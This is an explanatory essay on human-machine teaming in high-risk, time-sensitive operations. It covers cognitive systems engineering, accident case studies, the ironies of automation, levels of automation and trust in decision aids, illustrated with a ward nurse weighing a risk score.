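# Human-machine teaming in high-risk, time-sensitive operations: transparency, explanation and trust

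## What cognitive systems engineering is

Cognitive systems engineering is a branch of engineering and applied psychology concerned with work that people and intelligent machines do together. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) defines it as the analysis, modelling, design and evaluation of complex workplaces so that the people in them can work more safely and efficiently. Typical subjects are cockpits, reactor control rooms, command posts and hospital wards. The field got its name in the early 1980s, when computers had begun to take on diagnosis and planning as well as manual control. Its central claim is that engineers should design and test the people and machines that do a piece of work as one unit, called a joint cognitive system, because a machine that passes every test in isolation can still make the work worse.

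In an invented but ordinary case, a nurse on a surgical ward checks on a man at three in the morning, two days after his abdominal operation. He is paler than at midnight, breathes a little faster and gives a muddled answer to a simple question. Bedside software uses his heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level to calculate a score for the risk that he will deteriorate, and the score is low. The nurse has eleven other patients, and the only doctor on call is busy two floors down. If the man is bleeding internally, the nurse may have an hour in which calling the doctor would still help him. The nurse is the operator, the person who works with the machine during the operation. The software is a decision aid, which predicts or warns but leaves the decision to her. The hour is her time budget, the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment when action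 still helps.

Work of this kind is high-risk because errors can do serious harm, and time-sensitive because there is little time to find and correct them. A cashier works fast but can undo a mistake, while a bridge designer's mistake could be disastrous but there are months to check the calculations. The nurse faces both serious harm and little time, and her information is incomplete. *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020), a guide for US defence programmes, lists much the same conditions (high stakes, time pressure, shifting goals, ambiguity) as signs that a project needs this sort of engineering. The list should also include the rarity of failures, because a nurse who has seen a correct score on several hundred quiet nights has had almost no practice in dealing with a wrong one.

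### Accidents and what the operators could see

In the 1960s, engineers mostly treated a nuclear plant's reliability as depending on its technical parts. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory, also counted the operator as part of the system. He reasoned that no designer can foresee every combination of rare faults, so someone at the plant has to be able to improvise (Kant, 2016, *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*).

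In *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, Rasmussen (1969) reviewed 29 serious nuclear accidents reported between 1959 and 1965. Human action had started roughly three quarters of them, but only three resulted from a simple slip of the hand. Most began during start-up, experiments or maintenance, when the plant was in an unusual condition, and in nearly all of them Rasmussen judged that the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known the actual state of the system. He admitted that the cases were few and the judgements subjective. In about a third of them, staff had also departed from a prescribed procedure. He explained that a procedure written for a rare danger is clumsy in ordinary use, so people "improve" it and use up the safety margin without noticing.

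Two accidents in the 1970s made the same problem public. On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet was approaching Miami when the light confirming that the nose wheel was locked failed to come on. The crew levelled off at 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot and worked on the light. According to *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a case history by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control column could disengage the autopilot's altitude hold without moving the engagement lever. Investigators thought the captain might have leaned on the column as he turned to speak to the flight engineer. The aircraft began to descend. A single chime sounded when it was 250 feet below the set altitude, but the airline had disabled the flashing light that would also have warned the crew this close to the ground. A controller who saw an altitude reading of 900 feet doubted his equipment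 and asked the crew how things were coming along.

The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida, December 29, 1972* (1973), records that 94 passengers and five crew members died. The nose wheel had been locked all along, and both bulbs in the light had burned out. The Board blamed the crew for not watching the instruments during the last four minutes, and airlines responded mainly by training crews to divide up the work. That was sensible, but the falling altitude also appeared both in the cockpit and on the controller's screen, and no one acted on it in either place.

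On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania opened as it should but then failed to close, which let cooling water escape. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. A shift supervisor told the Commission that even on normal days, no fewer than 52 alarms had ever been lit. The panel showed pressure and temperature, but it did not show directly that the two readings together meant the water was turning to steam.

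The operators cut back the emergency cooling. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have stayed minor if they had left it running, but did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, the control room, and a warning memo that an engineer at the reactor's supplier had written 13 months earlier and that led to no new instructions. The crew had plenty of data but needed a display that related it to the question they were trying to answer.

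### The joint cognitive system

Hollnagel and Woods, in *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999), gave the new field its name and its unit of study. They define a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. People are cognitive systems, and so are some machines. They add that the fit between person and machine depends on both the operator's mental model of the machine and the image of the operator built into the machine, which consists of its designers' assumptions about what the operator knows and will do. The ward software is built on the assumption that somebody enters a fresh blood pressure on time. If the night shift is too busy for that, the score will be out of date, even though the staff and the software may both be working as intended.

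The name "cognitive systems engineering" caused some confusion. *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017) relays Hollnagel's point that it can mean either systems engineering done from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems. The founders intended the second meaning.

The practical difference is in what counts as success. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a hypothetical computer consultant of a kind then popular in artificial intelligence. The user supplies the data it requests, then accepts or overrides its solution. Its builders judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct. Woods pointed out that this design leaves the user to fetch data for the machine and filter out its bad solutions, with no help in the filtering. When users reject good solutions, the builders may see an "acceptance" problem and add conveniences such as automatic forms.

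By that standard, the ward software passes if its scores match what happened to past patients. When the joint system is the unit, the measure is how many deteriorating patients get help in time from the nurse and the software together, including on nights when the software is wrong. Woods's criterion was that the pair should do better than either could alone. He also described a double bind. The nurse answers for the outcome, but if she would face serious consequences for wrongly overriding a low score, she has little authority to override it in practice. She may end up accepting every score, or finding reasons to ignore them all.

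The case was mainly an argument about design, though Woods had some analysis to support it. He and Robert Sorkin had modelled a machine and a person as two decision makers in series. The pair could perform better or worse than the machine alone, depending on how readily the machine raised an alarm and how busy the person was. In that model, the machine's output was more useful as evidence than as a verdict to accept or reject. Woods also drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of people seeking help from human advisers about computing. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for a few facts, thought, and gave a solution, often to a problem related to the real one. In the better sessions, the two worked out together what the problem was. How far that applies to a bedside score, with an hour to act and no conversation, is less clear.

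It is also hard to say where a joint cognitive system ends. Sanderson reports a later definition in which it is a cognitive system combined with at least one other, or with an object or a rule that it uses in its work. A nurse with a paper chart fits this definition, and so does the nurse together with the software, the doctor on call and the hospital's rule about when to wake him. The analyst therefore has to set the boundary according to the work. Under this definition, though, the analyst cannot study the parts separately and add up the results. Sanderson describes a triad of agents, artifacts and the outside world whose elements are too closely linked for that, which is why the field's methods for analysing work require qualified people, authentic problems and representative tools.

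### The ironies of automation

The best-known argument in the field came from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She described a series of problems, each of which makes the next one worse.

A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that few people have thought about supporting. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

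Operators need skill to take over from automation, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around its target. After enough time spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall what they use often and learn it properly only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

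The operator also loses track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to a sudden failure has no time to prepare this way, and must either act on minimal information or spend time finding out more.

Monitoring an automated plant is also difficult for the operator. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring a written log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most serious problem is that the computer is there because it decides faster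 and takes more factors into account than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as they happen, and can judge only whether they look acceptable. There is little reason to think human judgement is good enough for this if it was not good enough to make the decisions.

Bainbridge also found an irony in training, the obvious remedy. The most successful automation may require the greatest spending on training, because it rarely needs a person and so operators learn little on the job. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. She also suggested that automatic systems fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work, and that nobody should build the plant if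 such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Bainbridge was also wary of good displays. She speculated that if a screen presents the process so well that the operator takes it in without thinking, the operator may learn little about how the process works, and may lack that knowledge when the screen is no use. This is an early form of the worry that showing people more can help them now but harm them later. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend this criticism to the discipline's own standard remedies, arguing that training, procedures and design can also enlarge the problems they are supposed to solve.

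The ward is a milder case than the control room. The nurse still sees and touches her patients all night, so she keeps her own sense of how they are doing. But if the software ranks the patients on every shift, she might get out of practice at ranking them herself.

### Situation awareness, workload and mental models

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The nurse perceives the pallor and the quicker breathing. She understands them by connecting them with the operation and suspecting a bleed. She anticipates that the blood pressure will drop within the hour and realizes that the doctor must be told before then. People can manage one level and fail at another. The crew near Miami did not perceive their altitude. The operators at Three Mile Island could see the pressure and temperature but did not understand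 what the two meant together.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. A stronger association would be surprising, because a nurse can understand the situation fully but have no doctor to call, or can make the right decision by following a rule without understanding much. The association also doesn't show how much performance would improve if a new display raised awareness.

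Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the task takes up. Eleven other patients add to the nurse's workload, and so does the software, because the nurse has to resolve the contradiction between its low score and the man's appearance. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another study, people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. Help seems to improve performance when workload is already high, provided that using the help adds little to that workload.

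A mental model is an idea of how something behaves that is good enough to predict it. The nurse needs one of the patient and one of the software. Suppose the patient takes a beta-blocker, a drug that holds the heart rate down. A nurse who knows this, and knows that the score depends heavily on heart rate, has a reason to discount the low score. Without knowing how the score works, she has two signals that disagree and no way to choose between them. A line on the screen listing the score's main inputs could help her decide, if she has time to read it.

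People with a poor mental model can mistake good data for an error. Rasmussen retold the story of the astronomer Lalande, who saw Neptune in 1795 but took it for a star. It had moved since his earlier observation, and because stars do not shift like that, he crossed out the first position, put a question mark beside the second and went on with his map. Rasmussen noted that reactor operators likewise tended to distrust readings that pointed to rare but dangerous states.

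### Recognition-primed decisions

Decision research long concentrated on what *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) calls the decision event, in which one person surveys a fixed set of options, weighs the consequences of each and picks the best. When the psychologist Gary Klein set out to study fire commanders, the first chief he interviewed told him the interview would be short because he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol (ShadowBox Training, *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, 2025).

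Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 experienced firefighters, with 23 years of service on average, each about a difficult and unusual incident. They identified 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, he had recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew, which brought a typical response to mind. The researchers called this a recognition-primed decision. If the commander has doubts, he imagines carrying out the action to see whether it would work, and changes it or tries another only if it would not.

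In one scenario in *Decision Making in Action*, for example, a commander finds fire in the laundry chute of a four-storey building and sends crews to the lower floors to put it out from above. They report that the fire has already passed them, and he sees smoke coming from the eaves. This changes his assessment of the fire, so he calls a second unit and switches everyone to searching for residents, all of whom get out.

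The interviews relied on memory, and the researchers largely inferred which alternatives had been open at each point. But Klein and colleagues looked first for deliberate comparison and considered other accounts only when they found none, which should have worked against their result. The finding describes how experienced commanders decide, not how well they do it. Experts also cannot always name what they recognise. In *Discovering Patterns in Joint Cognitive Systems at Work*, Woods and Hollnagel recall watching control-room crews in a simulator in the year after Three Mile Island. One operator kept moving to the reactor displays, and the observers could not tell what had prompted him. When they asked, the operators gave only vague, general answers.

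A decision aid that ranks options suits someone who is comparing them. The nurse at the bedside is more likely to be trying to work out what kind of case she has, so a display of how the man's readings have changed since midnight may help her more than a list of actions.

Recognition fails when a case resembles the wrong pattern, or none the person has seen before. In another scenario from the 1993 book, a banker with agonising facial pain sees an emergency physician, who suspects work stress, and then an internist, a dentist and an endodontist. None of them cures him, but a neurologist identifies the nerve disorder within five minutes. In Kant's summary of Rasmussen's later scheme, skill-based behaviour is automatic and rule-based behaviour draws on stored procedures, but an unfamiliar situation calls for knowledge-based behaviour, which is explicit thinking and planning. That requires time,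 which the nurse may not have, and knowledge of the process, which Bainbridge expected operators to lose once a machine did the routine work.

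## When a machine counts as a team member

If automating routine work leaves operators less prepared for everything else, designers have to decide how much to automate. For decades, most designers divided the work task by task. In 1951, while studying air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines (noticing patterns, improvising, exercising judgement) and what machines do better (fast, precise and repetitive work). A designer could then assign each task to whichever was better at it.

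The method needs data on how well people would perform each task in a system that does not exist yet. Price, who reviewed such methods in 1985, thought that nobody had this data and that probably nobody ever would. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) conclude in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that he has been right so far. The method also ignores how tasks depend on each other. On the ward, the software is better at arithmetic and the nurse is better at noticing that a man looks pale, but the software cannot calculate an up-to-date score until the nurse has taken his blood pressure.

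### Levels and stages of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, divided automation more finely in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The usual version of their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and may report afterwards. It always reports at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only when it calculates that a report is needed at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all. The ward software only displays a score, so it is near the bottom of the scale. If it paged the doctor unless the nurse cancelled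 within two minutes, it would be at level 6.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages, which cover the kind of help the ward software gives. A machine can acquire information, analyse it, select an action or carry the action out, and it can do each to a greater or lesser extent. A monitor that draws attention to an abnormal heart rate helps to acquire information. Software that calculates the risk score analyses information, software that advises the nurse to call the doctor selects an action, and a pump that changes a drug dose by itself carries one out. A hospital could automate the analysis completely and still leave every choice of treatment to its staff.

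"More automation" can therefore mean a higher level or a later stage, and researchers combine the two as the degree of automation. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe the result as a trade-off in which more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

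The 2014 analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). Performance tended to be better with more automation while the automation worked (average tau +0.51), but worse with more automation after it had broken down completely and the operator had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Workload tended to fall as automation increased (−0.24). So did situation awareness (−0.29), although only five of the eleven experiments that measured it found a loss, and two found a gain.

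The trade-off appeared strongest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which on the ward is the step from a risk score to a recommendation. Among the six experiments that included this step, tau for performance when operators took over after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers inferred that operators who still choose the actions stay familiar enough with the situation to take over. That is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured a takeover, and the same research group ran both. Tau also measures only how consistently performance fell, not by how much.

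### The trade-off in a control room

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies nuclear control rooms in Norway, doubt that the results apply to professionals doing complicated work. They looked at the other four experiments separately and found no consistent pattern. With more automation, airline pilots did better in routine conditions, military staff routing drones did worse, and air traffic controllers did about the same. Only the experiment with controllers measured a takeover.

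*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) also re-examines four older studies from nuclear plant simulators. In one, automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators new to such systems stepped in when something failed. The researchers identified 17 probable cases in the records where operators had lost track of the plant, but did not find the drop in performance they had expected. In another, the researchers tried to classify six realistic scenarios by level of automation, using records of which automatic devices had been active and for how long, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula. In a third, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people dealt with failures, though most participants were engineers working alone, and they could ignore the procedure system.

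Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) present the fourth study, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, as a test of the lumberjack effect. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full replica of a control room, using a computerised procedure system that did varying amounts of the work. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The predicted effects on workload and performance during failures did not appear.

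In their reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that a valve in the plant had failed, not the procedure system, and that a properly working aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They added that the study measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, when what matters in a failure is whether they know the current values. The study had no measure of routine performance for comparison and only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings of how far they had been "out of the loop" fitted the predicted trade-off.

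The objection about the valve seems decisive for the narrow question, because an experiment in which the automation keeps working cannot show what happens when it stops. But the result still matters for the ward, where most emergencies start with the patient and the software keeps working. Balfe and colleagues likewise found in *Impact of Automation* that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. The trade-off has reasonable support for novices doing laboratory tasks in which the automation breaks down, but Wickens and his colleagues accept that it remains largely untested for experienced crews.

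A machine can also help at several stages at once, and the parts can fail separately. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic control task that combined highlighting of certain aircraft on the display with a higher degree of automation. The combination could help when only the higher-degree automation failed. When the highlighting failed too, participants were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. A nurse with a risk score and a list of patients to check first could have the same difficulty if both used the same outdated blood pressure reading.

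### Joint activity and common ground

In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues approached the problem through the study of how people coordinate. Their paper, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, starts from joint activity, in which people intend to do something together and each person's actions depend on the others'. Two porters carrying a stretcher downstairs are engaged in joint activity, but porters cleaning separate rooms are not, even if they have the same supervisor and finish at the same time.

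Joint activity requires an agreement, usually unspoken, to keep working towards the shared goal and to warn the others when one can't. It also requires common ground, the relevant knowledge and assumptions that the parties can count on each other to share. They can lose common ground as the situation changes, so they keep checking and repairing it. The controller near Miami, for example, asked the crew how things were coming along because he had seen a strange altitude reading, but the crew was preoccupied with a light and could easily have thought he was asking about that.

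Matthew Johnson, a robotics researcher, and his colleagues turned these ideas into a design method in 2014. They named three properties that each party needs. Observability means the other parties can see the relevant parts of its state and of what it knows about the task. Predictability means they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan their own. Directability means they can influence what it does. The MITRE Corporation, which runs research centres for the US government, later included all three among its ten themes for designing human-machine teams.

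Johnson's method, called coactive design, begins by breaking the work down into parts and asking what each part requires. For each part, the analyst then considers who could do it, how reliably, and who else could help. Some help is essential, and some merely makes the work faster or more dependable. Every such dependence becomes a requirement for something that one party has to be able to observe, predict or direct. For the decision about the pale patient, the analysis might look like this:

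| Part of the work | Who can do it | Who depends on whom | What the design should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure blood pressure | The nurse | The software needs a fresh reading | The age of the last reading, and a reminder when it is too old |
| Calculate the risk | The software; the nurse only roughly | The nurse can use the score but could act without it | The main inputs, and training on the patients it tends to misjudge |
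| Notice pallor and confusion | The nurse | The software misses these signs unless she enters them | A quick way to enter them and update the score |
| Call the doctor | Either | The nurse may be with another patient when the score rises | A page to the doctor that she can cancel |

Someone using Fitts's method would assign the calculation to the software and stop there. Tracing the dependences shows that the calculation also relies on the nurse, so the screen should display when the last blood pressure was taken. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts on military uses of AI, makes the same general criticism of dividing tasks by who is better at them and cites Johnson's method as one that puts the dependences first.

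Coactive design also partly answers the question of how much to show an operator. An item belongs on the screen if somebody needs it to do their part of the work. The weakness is that the analyst has to identify this dependence in advance, and, as Rasmussen objected, no designer can foresee every combination of rare faults.

### The argument for building teammates

The argument for designing machines as teammates is that complex work is interdependent. Parties that depend on one another have to be able to observe, predict and direct one another, and engineers can give machines these abilities.

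Members of a team can depend on one another in different ways. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 papers reporting experiments on human-AI teams. One team consisted of a person and a face recognition system deciding whom to let into a building, and another of two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs from the air. Hughes and Habli borrow four kinds of interdependence from research on human teams. Members can contribute separately to a result, act in sequence, go back and forth in pairs, or all work together at once. A nurse who reads a score after the software has calculated it is working in sequence, whereas members of a resuscitation team all work together. The review identifies five distinct types of team, and Hughes and Habli question whether findings about one apply to another. They also criticize the usual definitions, which require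 an AI to be "acting as" a team member, as being of little use for telling a teammate from a tool. Dependence alone does not separate the two either, since a nurse also depends on her thermometer.

The more the parties' behaviour can vary, the more they have to observe and direct one another. The nurse needs very little insight into the thermometer, because it does one thing and almost always does it correctly. She needs more insight into software that can give a low score for several reasons. Every signal also takes time to read, and Klein and his colleagues listed limiting the time and effort spent on coordination as one of their ten challenges.

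Engineers can make a machine's state visible and give people ways to direct it, but getting the machine to observe and anticipate the person has proved harder. The National Academies describe an experiment in which two people and a "synthetic teammate" controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The synthetic teammate could communicate in restricted language, but it did not anticipate what information the people would need, so they had to ask for it, which delayed their work on the targets. They also adapted to its habits, and eventually coordination broke down across the whole team. Language models have since made the language part much easier, but a machine teammate also has to know when a colleague needs to be told something. The National Academies committee thought that coordinating as well as a good basketball team would require a very detailed model of each person, including how they vary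 from day to day.

Even if engineers solve all these problems, it does not follow that the machine is a team member. The argument shows that machines in interdependent work should be observable, predictable and directable, but a good tool can be all three. An infusion pump can display its rate, follow its programme exactly and stop at the press of a button, yet nobody thinks it shares responsibility for the patient. "Teammate" suggests that the machine has also taken on the goal and will answer for its share of the result.

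### Teammates, tools and handlers

The dispute is about as old as interactive computing. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces it to J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped for a cooperative partnership between people and computers, and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to augment human abilities.

The National Academies defend calling an AI system a "teammate." In their definition, a system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and functions interdependently with the other members. It does not have to be humanlike or anyone's equal, and designers should avoid encouraging people to see it that way. People can keep full control, since human teams also have leaders. The National Academies keep the word because it lets designers draw on three decades of research on teamwork, but they admit that nobody yet knows how much of that research applies to teams that include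 machines.

The committee and the objectors seem to use "responsibility" in different senses. For the committee it mostly means an assigned job, such as navigating while someone else flies, and a machine can have one. The objection is about being answerable when something goes wrong, which the committee's definition doesn't require. Once the committee has set aside humanness, equality and control, much of what it recommends could also describe a tool designed for interdependent work.

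Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, prefers that designers aim for such tools. Since 2020 he has argued that it is a mistake to put full human control and full automation at opposite ends of a single scale, because a design can have a lot of both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the user frames the picture, previews the result and decides when to take it. Shneiderman thinks that calling machines teammates obscures who is responsible and encourages designers to imitate people, when machines are most useful for abilities that people lack. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Communications of the ACM for its article *Can AI Make the Team?* that calling an AI a partner is a mistake because it treats the machine as human.

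The tool view is strongest on responsibility and less helpful about initiative. A camera can wait for its user, but a ward alarm is useful because it interrupts a nurse who is busy with someone else. To decide when an interruption is worthwhile, the alarm's designers need some account of what the nurse is doing and what she already knows. Research on teamwork is more useful for this than the camera example. Calling the alarm a teammate rather than a very good tool makes little difference to its design, but it could affect how people treat it. There is little evidence about that effect. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool" affect people's acceptance of AI, starts by observing that use of the word "teammate" has outpaced evidence of its effects.

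In November 2026, ten researchers presented a paper that separates these issues at BritCHI, a human-computer interaction conference in London. According to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, an account from RC Trust, the German research centre where two of them work, the paper distinguishes between what a system does, how people experience it, and what role and accountability it should have. An assistant might do a colleague's work and feel like a colleague, but be unable to carry legal or ethical responsibility. The paper reports no new experiments, but the distinction resolves a good part of the dispute. The National Academies are mainly concerned with what the system does, while Shneiderman and Etzioni worry about how people experience it and who will answer for it. "Human-machine teaming" can then describe work in which people and machines have to coordinate, without implying anything about the machine's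 moral standing.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Nathan Wood, a philosopher who writes mainly about military AI, proposes that people who work with autonomous and opaque systems think of themselves as handlers, like the handlers of military dogs. A handler cannot inspect the dog's reasoning but has trained with it, has seen it make mistakes, and can often sense when it is about to misbehave. The handler decides when to let the dog off the leash and is responsible for what it then does. Wood wants the future handlers of an AI system to take part in its training, try to trick it into failing, and help investigate its errors afterwards. He thinks familiarity builds trust more than transparency does, and notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would.

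That last example weakens Wood's argument as much as it supports it, since an owner's trust may be misplaced. He acknowledges in a footnote that familiarity leads to good predictions only when combined with some technical knowledge. He also lists ways machines differ from dogs. One fault can spread to every machine on a network, and the causes of failure, such as bad training data or electronic interference, give none of the signs that a frightened animal does. Attachment is another risk, and he cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

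The proposal suits a small military unit better than a hospital. A unit can train for months with one system, but several hundred nurses cannot all help develop the ward software, and an update may change its behaviour overnight. Holding each nurse responsible as a handler, without a handler's long experience, would recreate Woods's double bind of responsibility without real authority. Wood is right that a display can't easily replace practice with the machine's failures, but he offers no experiment to show how much practice is enough.

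### An autopilot, a search dog and a language model

The definitions give different results for an autopilot. It is hard to place on a scale of levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the FAA on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. Several dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that have no simple order. The four stages work somewhat better, since an autopilot mainly carries out actions that the crew has selected. An autopilot is also easy to direct and usually predictable. The one near Miami had very poor observability, because its engagement lever did not move when the altitude hold released. A clear warning would have corrected that without making the autopilot any more of a team member. It might already count as one under the National Academies' definition,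 which suggests that the definition is very broad. It would not meet Klein and Woods's standard, because it had no way to detect that the crew had stopped watching the altitude.

A search dog comes closer. Its handler observes its posture, predicts its behavior from long experience and directs it with commands, and the dog in turn watches the handler. In *Tools or Teammates?* (McCarthy, 2023), which raised the question among human factors researchers, the psychologist Nancy Cooke suggested regarding machine teammates as members of another species. People call the dog a teammate without expecting it to answer for a missed victim, so the word does not always imply shared responsibility. This slightly weakens the main objection. But a dog is obviously not human, and nobody is tempted to consult it about the search plan, as they might be with a machine.

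A language-model assistant's level of automation depends on how people set it up. The same model may suggest a sentence, or carry out a long series of actions and report at the end. People can direct it in ordinary language and correct it when it misunderstands, so it can build up common ground during a conversation, which no autopilot can do. It is less predictable, since a small change in the wording of a request may change the answer. Its observability is also uncertain, because its description of its own reasons is itself an output that may be wrong. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a "fluency trap" in which smooth interaction raises people's trust without improving their decisions.

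The research on degrees of automation gives limited guidance here. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that researchers established the lumberjack effect with people trained for a bounded task, whereas nearly a billion people now use generative AI, most without training and for almost any purpose. Researchers do not know whether the effect is stronger, weaker or different for these users. A nurse who asks an assistant about the pale man's symptoms may get a clear and sympathetic reply within seconds without learning how often such replies are wrong.

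## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the operator's attitude to the machine. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves reliance for a given task under given conditions. Reliance is following the machine's advice or leaving a task to it. For example, a nurse who does not know how often a machine assistant's replies are wrong may trust them anyway, and she may act on them whether or not she trusts them.

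*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work starts from, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. In this account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes what the operator intends to do, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect this process, including workload, self-confidence, the effort of switching the machine on, and time.

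People can rely on software they distrust, or trust software without relying on it. Suppose a nurse thinks the software that scores patients' risk is poor, because it has twice given low scores to patients who then collapsed. At four in the morning, one of her patients is vomiting, another has pulled out his drip, and she has no time to examine the other eight, so she relies on the software and leaves the ones with low scores alone. A senior colleague with twenty years in intensive care thinks the same software is excellent. But he has just examined a patient himself and is surer of his own judgement, so he calls the doctor despite a low score.

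There is some evidence for both cases. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 active-duty military aviators performed four simulated tasks at once, each with automation they could switch on. They were more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was higher. For the confident expert, Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation modelled on their own behaviour, although it performed as well as they did. In another, errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' reliance on it more in a city they knew than in one they didn't.

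### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record, such as the share of the ward's past scores that turned out right. Process is how the machine works, such as the score's heavy weight on heart rate, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether people are using it for that. If they built the score to catch infections, a nurse who uses it to check for bleeding is using it for something else.

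People often infer one ground for trust from another. A nurse who has seen only good scores may infer that the method is sound, and one who knows the method may guess where it will fail. Trust that rests on a single ground tends to be fragile. If the nurse trusts the software only for its record, she can't tell after a bad miss whether the next score is reliable. If she knows the software missed a patient because the patient took a beta-blocker, she can keep trusting the scores of patients who don't. Lee and See report experiments consistent with this, in which a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people were willing to rely on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

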